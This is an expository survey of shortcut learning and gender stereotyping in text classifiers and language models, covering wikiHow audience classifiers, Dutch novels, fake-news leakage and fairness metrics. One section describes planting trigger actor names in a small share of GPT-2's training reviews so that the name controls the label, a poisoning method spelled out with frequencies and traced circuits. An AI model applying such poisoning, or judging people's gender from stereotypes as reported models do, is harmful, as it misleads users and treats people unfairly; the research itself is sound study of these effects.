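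A model can rely on an easy cue even when a more accurate one is available. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier experiments by Hermann and Lampinen in which image models relied on a less predictive feature because its relation to the label was simpler. More recent experiments suggest that it is fairly predictable which cue a language model will rely on. The blog post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes versions of the language model Qwen3 fine-tuned on texts in which two properties always coincided. In one case, all the code was in Spanish and all the prose in English. When given Spanish prose or English code, the classifier relied on the language. The researchers calculated a strength score for each of 37 properties, and the scores predicted which property the classifier would rely on in 92.4% of held-out pairs. Properties that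 are visible throughout a text, such as its language, were among the strongest, and lying was among the weakest. The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, because AI agents wrote most of the code and nobody reviewed it in detail.

A pattern may be easy for a network to learn partly because it is frequent. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, notes that language models' predictions follow the frequencies of single words very early in training. It also suggests that networks may prefer patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that these patterns may tend to be simple. The early role of word frequency in *The Birth of Bias* fits a preference for either simple or frequent patterns.

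Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference as a trade-off. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. With $N$ training examples, the cost of a rule is

$$\text{cost} = L + N \cdot D$$

where $L$ is the number of bits needed to write down the rule and $D$ is the number of extra bits per example needed to correct its predictions. As an invented example, suppose a rule based on "makeup" has $L = 100$ and $D = 0.5$, while a rule that works out whom the guide addresses has $L = 1{,}100$ and $D = 0.1$. The makeup rule is cheaper up to 2,500 guides and more expensive after that.

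According to this theory, more data can remove a shortcut only if the better rule is more accurate on the training data. If almost no guide for men mentions makeup, the difference in $D$ is tiny, and the classifier may need far more guides than exist to switch rules. The theory also predicts that very large datasets can do harm, because the benefit of using complicated cues specific to the training sources then outweighs their added complexity. Marty and colleagues found that networks changed rules in the predicted order, but they tested this on images of handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, not on text.

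### Actor names planted in film reviews

It is hard to tell how much a single word in natural text affects a classifier's behaviour. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, avoided this problem by creating the shortcut themselves. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to label two-sentence excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. In a few of the 24,862 training reviews, they replaced an actor's name with a "good" name, such as Morgan Freeman, if the review was positive, or a "bad" name, such as Adam Sandler, if it was negative. The choice of actors was arbitrary. They then tested the classifier on new reviews, inserting either name regardless of the reviewer's opinion.

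With planted names in 0.3% of the training reviews, the model correctly labelled 84% of positive reviews that kept their original name, but only 54% of the same reviews when the "bad" name replaced it. The "good" name reduced accuracy on negative reviews even more. The table shows how these effects varied with how often the names appeared in training, averaged over four models trained with different pairs of actors.

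| Frequency of planted names in training | Approximate number of reviews | Accuracy on negative reviews, original name | Accuracy on negative reviews, "good" name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2 | 76% | 75% |
| 0.03% | 7 | 75% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 24 | 78% | 70% |
| 0.3% | 72 | 70% | 33% |
| 1% | 240 | 77% | 4% |

(One sentence in the paper gives 72 reviews as 0.03%, but the detailed results show that 0.3% is correct.) The effect is weak and inconsistent at 0.1%, where accuracy fell by 16 points for Morgan Freeman but hardly at all for Tom Hanks. At 1%, the classifier relies almost entirely on the name rather than the rest of the review.

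A classifier can learn to depend on a cue that, like a stereotypical word, does not always match the label. Eshuijs and colleagues also trained models on data in which each name occurred in 0.1% of the reviews, sometimes with the opposite of its usual label. When 80% of a name's reviews had its usual label, accuracy still fell by 4 points on reviews with the opposite label.

It is unclear how these frequencies apply to wikiHow, because the experiment never varied the size of the training set and so cannot show whether the share of examples or their number matters. If the share matters, 0.3% of 1,202 guides is only about four guides. If the number matters, 72 guides would be 6% of the collection, and a word like "makeup" might well appear in that many.

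Eshuijs and colleagues then traced the planted name through the network. Each layer of GPT-2 contains attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately. The researchers ran the model on a review with the planted name and on the same review with a random name. They then swapped one component's output between the two runs and measured how much the prediction changed. The feed-forward blocks, especially the one in the first layer, added information to the name's vector. A few attention heads in the last two layers carried that information to the final token, where the model makes its prediction. One head in the last layer contributed most.

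This route explains much, but not all, of the effect. Transferring only its activations into reviews with a random name reproduced 57% of the damage to positive reviews and 69% of the artificial gain on negative ones. Switching off the heads reduced the average accuracy loss from 30 points to 6. Eshuijs and colleagues also based an attribution method on these heads. More components took part when the planted name was rarer in training, so weaker shortcuts may be harder to locate.

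### How reliance grows during fine-tuning

*Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning* (Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux, 2025) studies when a shortcut appears in models trained to decide whether one sentence implies another. A well-known shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. It fails on pairs like "the lawyer followed the judge" and "the judge followed the lawyer", but a model can learn it because, as Lovering and colleagues report, "yes" is the correct answer for 90% of the training examples with this kind of overlap.

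Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux fine-tuned BERT on sets of 25 to 16,000 ordinary pairs. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the correct answers from the vectors in BERT's second-to-last layer. They did this both for ordinary pairs and for pairs on which word overlap and two related shortcuts fail. A higher score on the ordinary pairs than on the others is a sign that BERT relies on the shortcuts.

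| Fine-tuning pairs | Accuracy, ordinary pairs | Accuracy, pairs that defeat the shortcuts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.61 | −0.02 |
| 25 | 0.59 | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.68 | −0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| 8,000 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 16,000 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| 8,000 ordinary and 8,000 that defeat the shortcuts | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.00 |

The pretrained model showed no sign of the shortcuts. They appeared somewhere between 1,000 and 8,000 fine-tuning pairs, while accuracy on ordinary pairs was rising. The researchers conclude that reliance on the shortcuts grows with the size of the fine-tuning set, but in this layer the difference is no larger at 16,000 pairs than at 8,000. They could not fully explain the drop to 0.58, which was smaller in the last layer. Results from the mixed set suggest that the content of the data matters more than the amount,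 but its special pairs came from the same collection as the test pairs, which makes the test easier.

After fine-tuning on 16,000 ordinary pairs, BERT's own accuracy on the special pairs was still close to chance, although the logistic regression could recover 72% of the answers from BERT's vectors. The vectors evidently contained some relevant information that BERT's output did not use.

This result could still fit the theory of Marty and colleagues that more data should eventually drive out a simple shortcut. BERT may not have learned much about the task at 1,000 pairs, and 16,000 pairs with few counterexamples may not have been enough to make a better rule worthwhile. A classifier trained on only 961 wikiHow guides could also learn a shortcut. A single word is easier to detect than an overlap between two sentences, and GPT-2 came to rely on names after training on only 72 reviews.

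The models trained on more examples also received more updates. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux made five passes over every set in batches of eight, so they updated BERT's parameters 625 times with 1,000 pairs and 10,000 times with 16,000. The extra updates may account for some of the reliance on stereotypical words.

A model's gender associations can change because it trains for longer or because its training text changes. The LSTM in *The Birth of Bias* trained on the same Wikipedia text in all 40 passes, so its growing gender associations cannot reflect any change in how people write. If wikiHow's editors remove "men" from a guide, the training data changes, and a new classifier can end up with different weights after the same number of steps. A fair comparison of classifiers trained on old and new texts therefore has to keep the amount of training the same. Otherwise, the effect of extra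 steps could look like an effect of the editing.

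## What classifiers of author and audience gender have learned

Eshuijs and colleagues knew which shortcut to look for because they had planted actors' names in film reviews. When a classifier learns from ordinary novels, blogs or how-to guides, researchers don't know its shortcuts in advance. They can look up its most influential words, check whose texts it misclassifies, and test it on texts from another source. They have found that the influence of stereotypical words varies a good deal between classifiers, and that the same word can point to women in one collection and to men in another.

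### Dutch novels

In *These are not the Stereotypes You are Looking For*, Koolen and van Cranenburgh (2017) studied 401 Dutch-language novels, about half of them by women, that sold or circulated especially well between 2009 and 2012. They first counted words in 66 ready-made categories, such as emotions, numbers and work, and found significant differences between female and male authors in 48 of them. Women used more pronouns and emotion words, and men used more articles, numbers and words about work. Most of the large differences fitted gender stereotypes, although women also used more words about thinking and reasoning. The stereotypical differences remained when they looked only at suspense novels and general fiction.

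Differences between the novels by women and those by men in this collection may not be due only to the author's gender, because several other things vary with it. In general fiction, the novels by women were mostly translations, while more of those by men were originally in Dutch. Suspense includes a Dutch subgenre, the "literary thriller", which has its own style and is typically written by women. In a national survey of about 14,000 people, men hardly read the female authors in the collection, so some of these authors may have written with female readers in mind. A classifier of author gender could therefore score well by recognising translations, literary thrillers or books written for women.

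Koolen and van Cranenburgh reduced these problems with a second collection of 50 novels, all originally written in Dutch and nominated for one of two major literary prizes. Men's and women's use of work-related words differed by 0.75 standard deviations in the first collection but by less than 0.1 among the nominees. Some other differences grew, including those in negations and positive emotions, but none was statistically significant with so few books.

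The researchers then trained a support vector machine, which here gives each word a single weight, much as logistic regression does. For the bestsellers, they trained it on four fifths of the novels at a time and tested it on the rest. They also applied a classifier trained on the bestsellers to the prize nominees.

| | Bestsellers | Prize nominees |
|---|---|---|
| Novels by women, correctly labelled | 170 of 196 | 12 of 24 |
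| Novels by men, correctly labelled | 151 of 191 | 24 of 26 |
| F1, averaged over both classes | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The 26 men include a transgender man whose novel came out before his transition. If the classifier had erred as often as it did on the bestsellers, it would have mislabelled about three of the 24 female nominees. It mislabelled twelve, too many to put down to chance. Probably it had partly learned to tell popular genres from literary fiction and, because the training data's literary novels originally written in Dutch were mostly by men, took a prize-worthy style as evidence of a male author.

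Stereotypical words do not obviously account for these errors. The 20 words with the largest weights were mostly pronouns and other function words. Koolen and van Cranenburgh also looked at less common words that distinguished the two classes. "Champagne" and "aunt" pointed to women, but so did "lock" and "speech", and the verb for ironing clothes pointed to men. They warn against reading much into any such list, because the classifier uses thousands of words and its prediction can change several times after the top 20 are counted. A classifier can evidently depend on genre through many small weights, without any single word revealing that it does.

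### Conversations and blogs

If a classifier has learned how women and men write in general, it should also work on texts from another source. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with their two English collections, the social-media conversations and the blogs. Both contain equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5.

| Training texts | Test texts | Logistic regression | RoBERTa |
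|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Conversations | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Blogs | Blogs | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Conversations | Blogs | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Blogs | Conversations | 0.51 | 0.55 |

RoBERTa's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points when it was trained on one collection and tested on the other, whichever collection it was trained on. It was then barely better than guessing on the conversations but still fairly accurate on the blogs. The version trained on conversations even did better on the blogs than on the conversations. The blogs are probably easier because they have about 7,400 words per author, compared with 700 in the conversations. Chen and colleagues doubt that any of these classifiers is of practical use on new kinds of text. That seems right for the logistic regression, which lost nearly all of its advantage over guessing, but a little harsh for a RoBERTa with an accuracy of 0.69.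 The two directions are not quite comparable, since the conversations came from about 18 times as many authors as the blogs.

RoBERTa reached 0.71 and logistic regression 0.67 on the Spanish part of the conversations. Spanish was easier than English, perhaps because its adjectives, like Italian ones, agree in gender with the person they describe ("cansada" or "cansado" for "tired"). Length can't explain the difference, because the Spanish texts were much shorter, at about 260 words per author.

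To find out whether the signs of gender differ, the researchers measured up to 46 properties of each text, such as sentence complexity, emotional tone and the share of adjectives. They tested which were associated with the author's gender when the others were held constant. Women used more adjectives than men in the English conversations, but men used more in the Spanish ones. Adverbs were associated with female authors in Spanish, but not with either gender in English.

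The two English collections differed mainly in which properties were significant. Of the grammatical properties, only auxiliary verbs and names of people, places and the like were significant in both. Adjectives were significant only in the conversations, and subordinating conjunctions such as "because" only in the blogs. Sample size may explain some of this, as a very small difference becomes significant with 76,000 authors but not with 4,000. But it cannot explain the properties that were significant only in the smaller collection, such as the readability scores, so the signs of gender seem to depend on the kind of text.

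Topics led to the errors that look most like stereotyping. Chen and colleagues used a program to sort the English conversations into 100 topics and checked RoBERTa's errors in the most common ones. RoBERTa was more likely to mislabel men as female when they wrote about shoes and handbags or about furniture, and women as male when they wrote about games. In general, when one gender wrote about a topic more often, the classifier made more errors about the other gender there.

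Topics are only part of the problem, though. Across all topics, the classifier mislabelled 48% of the men as women, but only 34% of the women as men. The error rate for men who write about handbags therefore has to be well above 48% to show that the topic misled the classifier. Among authors aged 13 to 17, the classifier mislabelled 63% of the boys and 31% of the girls. The 16-year-old boy in the study of Dutch tweets is a similar case. Teenagers made up only about 3% of the authors, so the classifier had few examples of how boys write.

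Some of the same researchers have since proposed a task that does not involve inferring who wrote a text. For *Feels Feminine to Me*, Chen, Falk and colleagues collected 5,100 human ratings of how gendered a text's style seems. Women were more likely to call a text feminine, and men and non-binary people were more likely to call it masculine. A classifier trained on such ratings would not predict the writer's identity. But stereotypical words would be legitimate evidence for it, because the labels record impressions, and which texts it labeled feminine would depend on who did the rating.

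### Guides for women and for men

The wikiHow guides are labeled differently, by the audience named in the title. Fanton and colleagues built the corpus in 2023 from the latest version of each guide, so it could not be used to study how editing had changed the guides. They later studied this by comparing early and revised versions. The first finding from the 2023 corpus is that writers specify a female audience almost five times as often as a male one, with 993 guides for women and 209 for men.

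The guides also set different goals. Titles begin with "be" in 12% of the guides for women and 10% of those for men. The most common next words are "popular" and "cute" for women and "cool" and "more" for men, as in *Be More Physically Attractive*. Girls have a guide to being cute at school, but boys don't. Even guides with the same title can give different advice. *Act Like a Kid Again* tells girls to eat well without obsessing about their bodies and to avoid too much sugar, but it tells boys to eat all the snacks and sweets they loved as children.

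The researchers compared classifiers that used different information about each guide. The table gives their macro F1 on the test set.

| Information available to the classifier | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| None (always answers "women") | 0.47 |
| Length of the guide | 0.47 |
| Words in the title | 0.57 |
| Words in the guide | 0.59 |
| Style, such as punctuation and parts of speech | 0.58 |
| Words, style and length together | 0.71 |
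| Vectors from a RoBERTa without fine-tuning | 0.68 |

Words and style seem to complement each other, since combining them worked much better than using either alone. The difference between 0.71 and 0.68 is weak evidence of which approach is better, because the test set contains few guides for men. The combined classifier found 9 of the 14 guides for men in the test set and 12 of the 23 in the development set, or 57% overall. It correctly classified 85% of the guides for women.

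Its ten strongest clues for a female audience were "hadn't", "wasn't", "cute", "makeup", "ourselves", "bag", "skirt", "outfit", "move" and "sleep". Half are about appearance. The ten for a male audience were "man", "product", "boy", "yourselves", "o", "dance", "theirs", "shoe", "hers" and "person". This list includes two group terms, "man" and "boy", but no obviously masculine trait or hobby, so the classifier used stereotypical attributes mainly as evidence of a female audience.

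On wikiHow, "bag" is a clue to female readers, but "shoe" is a clue to male ones. The second result is surprising because writing about shoes and handbags made men look like women in the social-media conversations. The tasks differ, as one is about writers and the other about readers, but a list of feminine words drawn up in advance would probably have included "shoe" and been wrong about the wikiHow classifier.

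It is also odd that the women's list contains no group term, although "girls" is the most common way to name the audience in the titles. Perhaps "girl" also occurs often in guides for men, such as in advice on talking to girls. A classifier that only counts words cannot distinguish uses of "girl" that refer to the reader from those that refer to someone the reader has a crush on.

### Group terms and attributes in a fine-tuned model

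A fine-tuned language model can use the surrounding words to make this distinction, and its list of influential words is different. In 2024, Fanton and Roth fine-tuned RoBERTa on the same English guides and reached a macro F1 of 0.86, much higher than 0.71. Some of the improvement may come from their new division of the guides, which gave the test set 21 guides for men and the same proportion of guides for men as the training set.

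They scored the words with integrated gradients, a method that divides a prediction among the words of the text, and averaged the scores over the guides. Now "girl" and "girls" ranked highest for women, and "men" and "guy" for men. The published lists give the 40 highest-scoring tokens for each audience, and the table separates the group terms in these lists from the stereotypical attributes. The ranks leave out punctuation and word fragments, and the totals are sums of the scores.

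| | Guides for women | Guides for men |
|---|---|---|
| Highest group terms | "girl" (1st), "girls" (2nd) | "men" (1st), "guy" (2nd) |
| Highest stereotypical attributes | "makeup" (10th), "pretty" (14th), "pink" (17th) | "gentleman" (12th), "nerd" (20th), "handsome" (27th) |
| Total score of group terms | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Total score of stereotypical attributes | 0.12 | 0.01 |

"Makeup" is the only stereotypical attribute in either top ten, but the totals suggest that such words matter for women. Although words like "pretty", "skirt" and "dress" have small scores individually, together with "makeup" and "pink" they add up to more than a third of the total for group terms. The corresponding share for men is about 6%. Adding up averages is crude, since few guides contain all of these words and "dress" can also be a verb. But the simple classifier of 2023 showed the same asymmetry, with many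 appearance words for women and none for men.

Because of this asymmetry, if an editor removed every group term, the classifier might more easily misclassify a guide for men than a guide for women. The guide for women would often still contain words that the classifier could use, such as "makeup" or "skirt", while the guide for men would have fewer words left that point to men.

Some influential words fit neither group. "Your" had the third-highest score for women and "you" the fifth, although wikiHow addresses all its readers as "you". "School" ranked above "pretty" and "pink", probably because so many of the guides for women are written for schoolgirls. Gendered pronouns are also hard to interpret. "Her" pointed to women and "him" to men, whereas "hers" had pointed to men in the 2023 classifier. "Her" can refer to a reader's friend, a role model or a love interest, and an average over all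 guides mixes these uses.

### Italian endings and negations

Fanton and Roth repeated the experiment in Italian with 143 guides for women and 100 for men. The model they chose, an Italian version of BERT, reached a macro F1 of 0.83 after training on only 194 guides. The test set had only 25 guides, so this figure is very uncertain. Two other Italian models scored 0.92, but the researchers had to choose before seeing the test results, and their chosen model had classified all 24 guides in the development set correctly. Models pretrained on many languages scored 0.70 to 0.80.

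The Italian classifier relied less on group terms than the English one did. Six of the ten highest-ranked words for men were group terms in English, compared with three in Italian: "uomini" (men), "uomo" (man) and "ragazzo" (boy). Many of the other top Italian words were marked for grammatical gender. Eight of the top ten words for women were feminine, and all ten for men were masculine. The longer list for men includes the masculine forms of "tired", "proud", "lucky" and "worried". Writers have to choose a masculine or feminine ending when they describe the reader with these adjectives, and the classifier used that ending. The list is therefore not evidence that wikiHow's male readers are especially tired or worried.

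Fanton and Roth conclude that models in both languages rely on references that reinforce stereotypes. Their token lists support this for English but not really for Italian, where none of the 40 highest-scoring tokens for either audience is a stereotypical attribute like "makeup" or "nerd". This may be because gendered endings already indicate the audience, so such words add little. An Italian guide of any length is likely to contain at least one adjective that agrees with the reader's gender, whereas an English guide may have no group term for several paragraphs.

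The researchers also emphasise negation. "Hadn't" and "wasn't" headed the list for women in the 2023 classifier, and "non" (not) was among the top ten for women in Italian. This worries them because, according to psychological research, telling somebody not to do something, or remarking that they did not do it, implies that one might have expected them to. Their example is a guide for teenage girls on looking beautiful in front of an ex-boyfriend, which advises the reader not to give in too easily on a date. The advice assumes that the boy will take the initiative and that the girl's role is to hold back.

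This is a plausible reading of that guide, but the classifiers provide only weak support for a general pattern. The 40 highest-scoring tokens for women in the fine-tuned English model include no negation. "Hadn't" and "wasn't" are also past-tense forms, which are more typical of anecdotes than of warnings. The high-scoring form in Italian fits the researchers' concern better. It is "Non" with a capital letter, which typically begins a sentence, often a command such as "Don't worry". Somebody would have to read a sample of these sentences to find out whether guides for women contain more prohibitions.

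### Gender guesses by prompted language models

All the classifiers so far learned their clues from labelled examples. A general language model can also guess gender without any when asked, using clues from its earlier training. It might use context better than a word counter, since it can identify who did what in a sentence.

Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, asked nine models for the likely gender of a person in a very short scene. The scenes used 124 places, jobs, sports and other concepts that people associate with women or men. For example, somebody shops at a cosmetics store in one version and merely walks past it in another. The researchers compared the answers with those for a neutral scene, such as a person walking down the street.

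When the person merely came across something associated with women, such as by walking past it, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over all the concepts, such incidental mentions had 73% of the effect of a direct connection. The researchers call an irrelevant word's influence on what a model writes "semantic leakage". They also found it in sentences without any gender stereotype. Given a sentence about Henry liking koalas and asked about Michael's favourite food, the models tended to give an answer related to koalas.

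For four of the models, the researchers also measured the probability that the next word would be "she" or "he". An incidental mention multiplied the odds of the stereotypical pronoun by about 1.9 on average, and a direct connection by about 2.2. Neutral concepts such as a coffee shop also moved the probabilities slightly towards "she", though much less than concepts associated with women did, so the neutral scenes were not a perfect comparison.

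These models therefore share some of the weakness of a logistic regression, which gives "makeup" the same weight whether the reader wears it or ignores it. But the scenes contain almost no other information, and the question encourages guessing. A real how-to guide would contain better clues, which might outweigh the leakage. Eight of the nine models are also small, with three to eight billion parameters, and the ninth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is from 2025.

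Speeches in the European Parliament are a more realistic test. Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models could identify a speaker's gender and found that they often mistook women for men. OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than models with downloadable weights. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *ParlAI Vote*, counted the reasons in GPT-4o's written explanations for 792 confident but wrong answers. The explanations included an assertive style as a sign of a man 515 times and an emotional style as a sign of a woman 183 times.

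Topics caused errors in the model much as they had in the conversation classifier. Among the errors whose explanations mentioned the economy, 145 were women labelled as men and 31 were men labelled as women. Among those that mentioned human rights, 3 were women labelled as men and 65 were men labelled as women. Fine-tuning did not solve the problem and often made the results for women worse.

These counts should be read with some caution. "Assertive" is GPT-4o's description of a speech, not a word the speaker used, and a model's explanation does not necessarily reveal what determined its answer. Lin and colleagues also counted only errors. If GPT-4o called speeches assertive just as often when it was right, the word would do less to explain why it was wrong.

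*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) gives an example of how a model can mix good and bad evidence in one explanation. The model had to guess the gender of a Reddit user who recalled a canoe trip with "buddies" and described the group as "city boys". "Boys" is reasonable evidence because the writer applies it to himself and his friends. But its explanation also included the user's position as treasurer of a canoe club, which it described as a role that people often associate with men.

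Models can also guess gender from facts about a person's life. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) removed explicit gender from descriptions of people's social circumstances and found that models still used their associations between gender and the remaining details to help predict a gender. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama had similar associations, while a version of Mistral stood out from the other models. The associations therefore seem to depend at least as much on how a developer trained the model as on its size.

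A person's writing style can affect a model's responses even if nobody asks about gender. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), researchers varied the wording of requests for help with professional writing, using patterns more common among women or among men. The wording changed the models' responses more than an explicit clue such as a name did. Models tend to imitate the style of a request, but this could not fully explain the difference. The researchers suggest that models treat style as a proxy for gender, partly because they found information about both in nearly the same places inside the model.

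*DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models 212 everyday questions that contained no clue to who was asking, and told the models to infer the person's gender and other characteristics. The only defensible answer was that one cannot know, but GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed almost every time. Most models guessed "male" far more often than "female". Explanations for "female" guesses usually cited care, empathy or planning. In one case, a model attributed a question about what to know before a cruise to a woman because the person was planning ahead.

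The instruction to infer a gender makes guessing more likely, so these rates do not measure how often the models make such assumptions in ordinary use. But GPT-5 was given the same instruction and almost always declined to guess. Panda and colleagues also found that, without further training, the other models guessed much less when the prompt encouraged them to abstain, which the wikiHow classifiers cannot do.

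## Why a test score does not show what a classifier relies on

Fanton and Roth's English classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.86, but this score alone does not show whether the classifier relied more on "girls" or on "makeup". A test score depends only on the predictions and the correct labels, not on the reasons for the predictions. Relying on stereotypical words often does not cause many errors in the test, so a high score does not rule it out.

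### Two classifiers with the same score

The argument has five steps:

1. Researchers usually pick their test texts at random from the same collection as their training texts.
2. A stereotypical word that predicts the label in the training texts therefore predicts it about equally well in the test texts.
3. A classifier that relies on the word makes its errors mainly on stereotype-inconsistent texts, whose labels are the opposite of what their stereotypical words suggest. Such texts are rare in both sets.
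4. A classifier that ignores the word makes errors too, because the other evidence is often weak or hard to detect.
5. Accuracy depends on how many texts a classifier gets wrong, not on which ones, so the two classifiers can score the same.

Suppose a test set contains 50 guides for women and 50 for men, and the stereotypical words fit the label in 90 of the 100. Classifier A relies only on these words, so it gets those 90 guides right and the other 10 wrong. Classifier B does not use them and gets 81 of the 90 and 9 of the 10 right, so both classifiers score 90%.

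| | Number of guides | Correct, classifier A | Correct, classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| For women, consistent | 45 | 45 | 41 |
| For women, inconsistent | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| For men, consistent | 45 | 45 | 40 |
| For men, inconsistent | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Accuracy | | 90% | 90% |

Both classifiers find 45 of the 50 guides for each audience, so their macro F1 is also the same, at 0.90.

The tie depends on the mix of texts. If $s$ is the share of consistent texts, and $a_c$ and $a_i$ are a classifier's accuracies on consistent and inconsistent texts, then

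$$\text{accuracy} = s\,a_c + (1-s)\,a_i$$

For classifier A this is $s$, and for classifier B it is always 0.9. If 95% of the texts were consistent, A would score five percentage points higher than B, and a researcher who compared the two on a development set would choose A. If only half of the texts were consistent, A would do no better than chance.

### A news corpus that rewards the wrong rule

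A popular collection of true and false news articles is an extreme case of step 2. It contains 21,417 true articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Classifiers trained on it routinely reach about 99% accuracy. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, investigated how they reach it.

Leakage explains part of the high score. Each article has a subject field, and true and false articles never share a subject, so a classifier given only this field was right every time. The name "Reuters" occurred in 99.2% of the true articles and almost none of the false ones. Nearly a fifth of the test articles were exact copies of training articles. But removing all of this lowered the F1 of a logistic regression only from 0.994 to 0.981, and deleting the 1,000 most influential remaining words still left it at 0.926. The classifier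 had learned to recognise the house style of a news agency. Its strongest clues included "said" and the names of weekdays for true articles, and "video" and "featured image" for false ones.

The collection contains no false articles from Reuters and no true ones from the flagged outlets. Verma points out that a rule for recognizing publishers therefore fits the training data as well as a rule for recognizing truth, and is far easier to learn. The wikiHow guides are presumably a milder case, since some guides for men mention topics such as skincare.

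To see what happens when the shortcut weakens, Verma trained classifiers on some subjects and tested them on others. The F1 of the best linear classifier fell from 0.99 to 0.81. Much of this drop occurred because only 12% of the new test articles were false, compared with 46% before, and F1 depends on that proportion. With the original proportion restored, the score was 0.94. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, did slightly better than the linear classifier on the ordinary test but fell to 0.69 on the new subjects, even with the proportion restored. Its score on a development set from the old subjects was 0.9995, so a researcher who chose it by the usual procedure would not have seen the problem.

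The classifiers also failed on 1,267 short political statements from another collection, where all of them were less accurate than a program that always answers "true". This test is a little unfair because the statements are about 18 words long and the articles about 400, but the results from the new subjects do not have this problem.

Performance barely dropped on later articles from the same collection, apparently because the publishers kept their house styles. Newer texts are therefore a poor test for shortcuts if the writers' habits have not changed.

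### Counting errors by group

Several measures can separate classifiers A and B. The most direct is accuracy on the stereotype-inconsistent texts alone:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{inc}} = \frac{\text{inconsistent texts with a correct prediction}}{\text{all inconsistent texts}}$$

Accuracy on inconsistent texts is 0% for A and 90% for B. These texts are usually identified with a list of stereotypical words, so the measure misses any shortcut that is not on the list. "Wasn't", which pointed to women in the 2023 wikiHow study, is unlikely to have been on such a list. The figure is also imprecise because inconsistent texts are rare. With 9 correct out of 10, the true accuracy could plausibly be between 55% and nearly 100%. A low value can also mean that the classifier does badly on all texts, so it makes sense to report its accuracy on consistent texts as well.

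Worst-group accuracy divides the test set into groups and keeps the lowest result:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{worst}} = \min_{g}\ \text{Acc}_g$$

For the four groups in the table, worst-group accuracy is 0% for A and 80% for B. This measure prevents good results on a large group from hiding poor results on a small one, but it leaves out every group except the worst, as well as any group that nobody thought to define. It is also very noisy, since B's 80% comes from five guides and one more error would make it 60%.

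D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained ten versions of a skin-condition classifier. The versions differed more in their accuracy on some skin types than in their overall accuracy. The researchers shuffled the skin-type labels among the images to see how much variation would arise by chance. Chance could easily explain the variation for a skin type with 109 images, but less easily for one with 798.

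Both of these measures require someone to label the stereotypical content of each text. The gap in true positive rates requires only each person's gender and the correct answer. The true positive rate is another name for recall, computed here separately for women and men. For a class $y$, such as "surgeon", let $Y$ be the correct class, $\hat{Y}$ the predicted one and $G$ the person's gender. Then

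$$\text{TPR}_{g,y} = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid G=g,\ Y=y), \qquad \text{Gap}_y = \text{TPR}_{\text{women},y} - \text{TPR}_{\text{men},y}$$

When gender is itself the label, the equivalent is the difference in recall between the two classes. It is zero for both A and B, because each makes as many errors on guides for women as on guides for men. If all ten inconsistent guides were for men, A would classify all 50 guides for women correctly but only 40 of the 50 for men, a gap of 20 points, while B could still classify 45 of each correctly. So the gap detects a shortcut that causes more errors for one gender than the other, but not one that affects both equally.

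Equal error rates can also hide inequality in who is wrongly blamed. Authorship attribution means deciding which of several suspects wrote a text, for example to identify who runs an abusive account. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)Fair Mistakes on Social Media*, tested it on Reddit users who had stated their gender next to their usernames. They trained classifiers on about 5,000 words from each of 4, 8 or 16 suspects and tested them on newer comments by the same people. The share of misattributed comments did not differ significantly between genders.

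The second test left the true author off the list of suspects, so every answer was wrong. The classifier attributed both women's and men's comments more often to suspects of the author's own gender. With 16 suspects, the evidence was weaker but still significant. If a woman writes abuse and is not on the list, the women who are on it run a higher risk of a false accusation than the men do. A true positive rate cannot reveal this, because the test has no true positives. This test is also more realistic than the first, since investigators rarely know that the culprit is among their suspects.

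### The gender gap in predicted occupations

The best-known use of the true positive rate gap is in *Bias in Bios*. De-Arteaga and colleagues took each person's occupation, one of 28, from the first sentence of a biography and trained classifiers to predict it from the rest. They compared three methods: a logistic regression on which words occur, a logistic regression on the average of the words' vectors, and a recurrent neural network, which reads the words in order. They trained each one twice, once on the full text and once without explicit gender words: the person's first name, pronouns such as "she" and "his", and the titles "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms".

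Deleting these words made the gaps smaller but left the accuracy of all three methods roughly the same, which shows that classifiers with similar scores can behave differently. It also shows that the original classifiers did not need the pronouns to reach their accuracy.

The classifiers tended to miss women in occupations with few women and men in occupations with few men. The table gives the correlation between the gap in each occupation and its percentage of women.

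| Method | With explicit gender words | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Logistic regression on average word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

These correlations measure how closely the gaps follow the existing imbalance, not how large the gaps are. Even without the gender words, some occupations had large gaps.

A gap of this kind makes an existing imbalance worse. If $\pi$ is the share of women in an occupation, their share among the people whom the classifier correctly identifies is

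$$\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}_{\text{women}}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}_{\text{women}} + (1-\pi)\,\text{TPR}_{\text{men}}}$$

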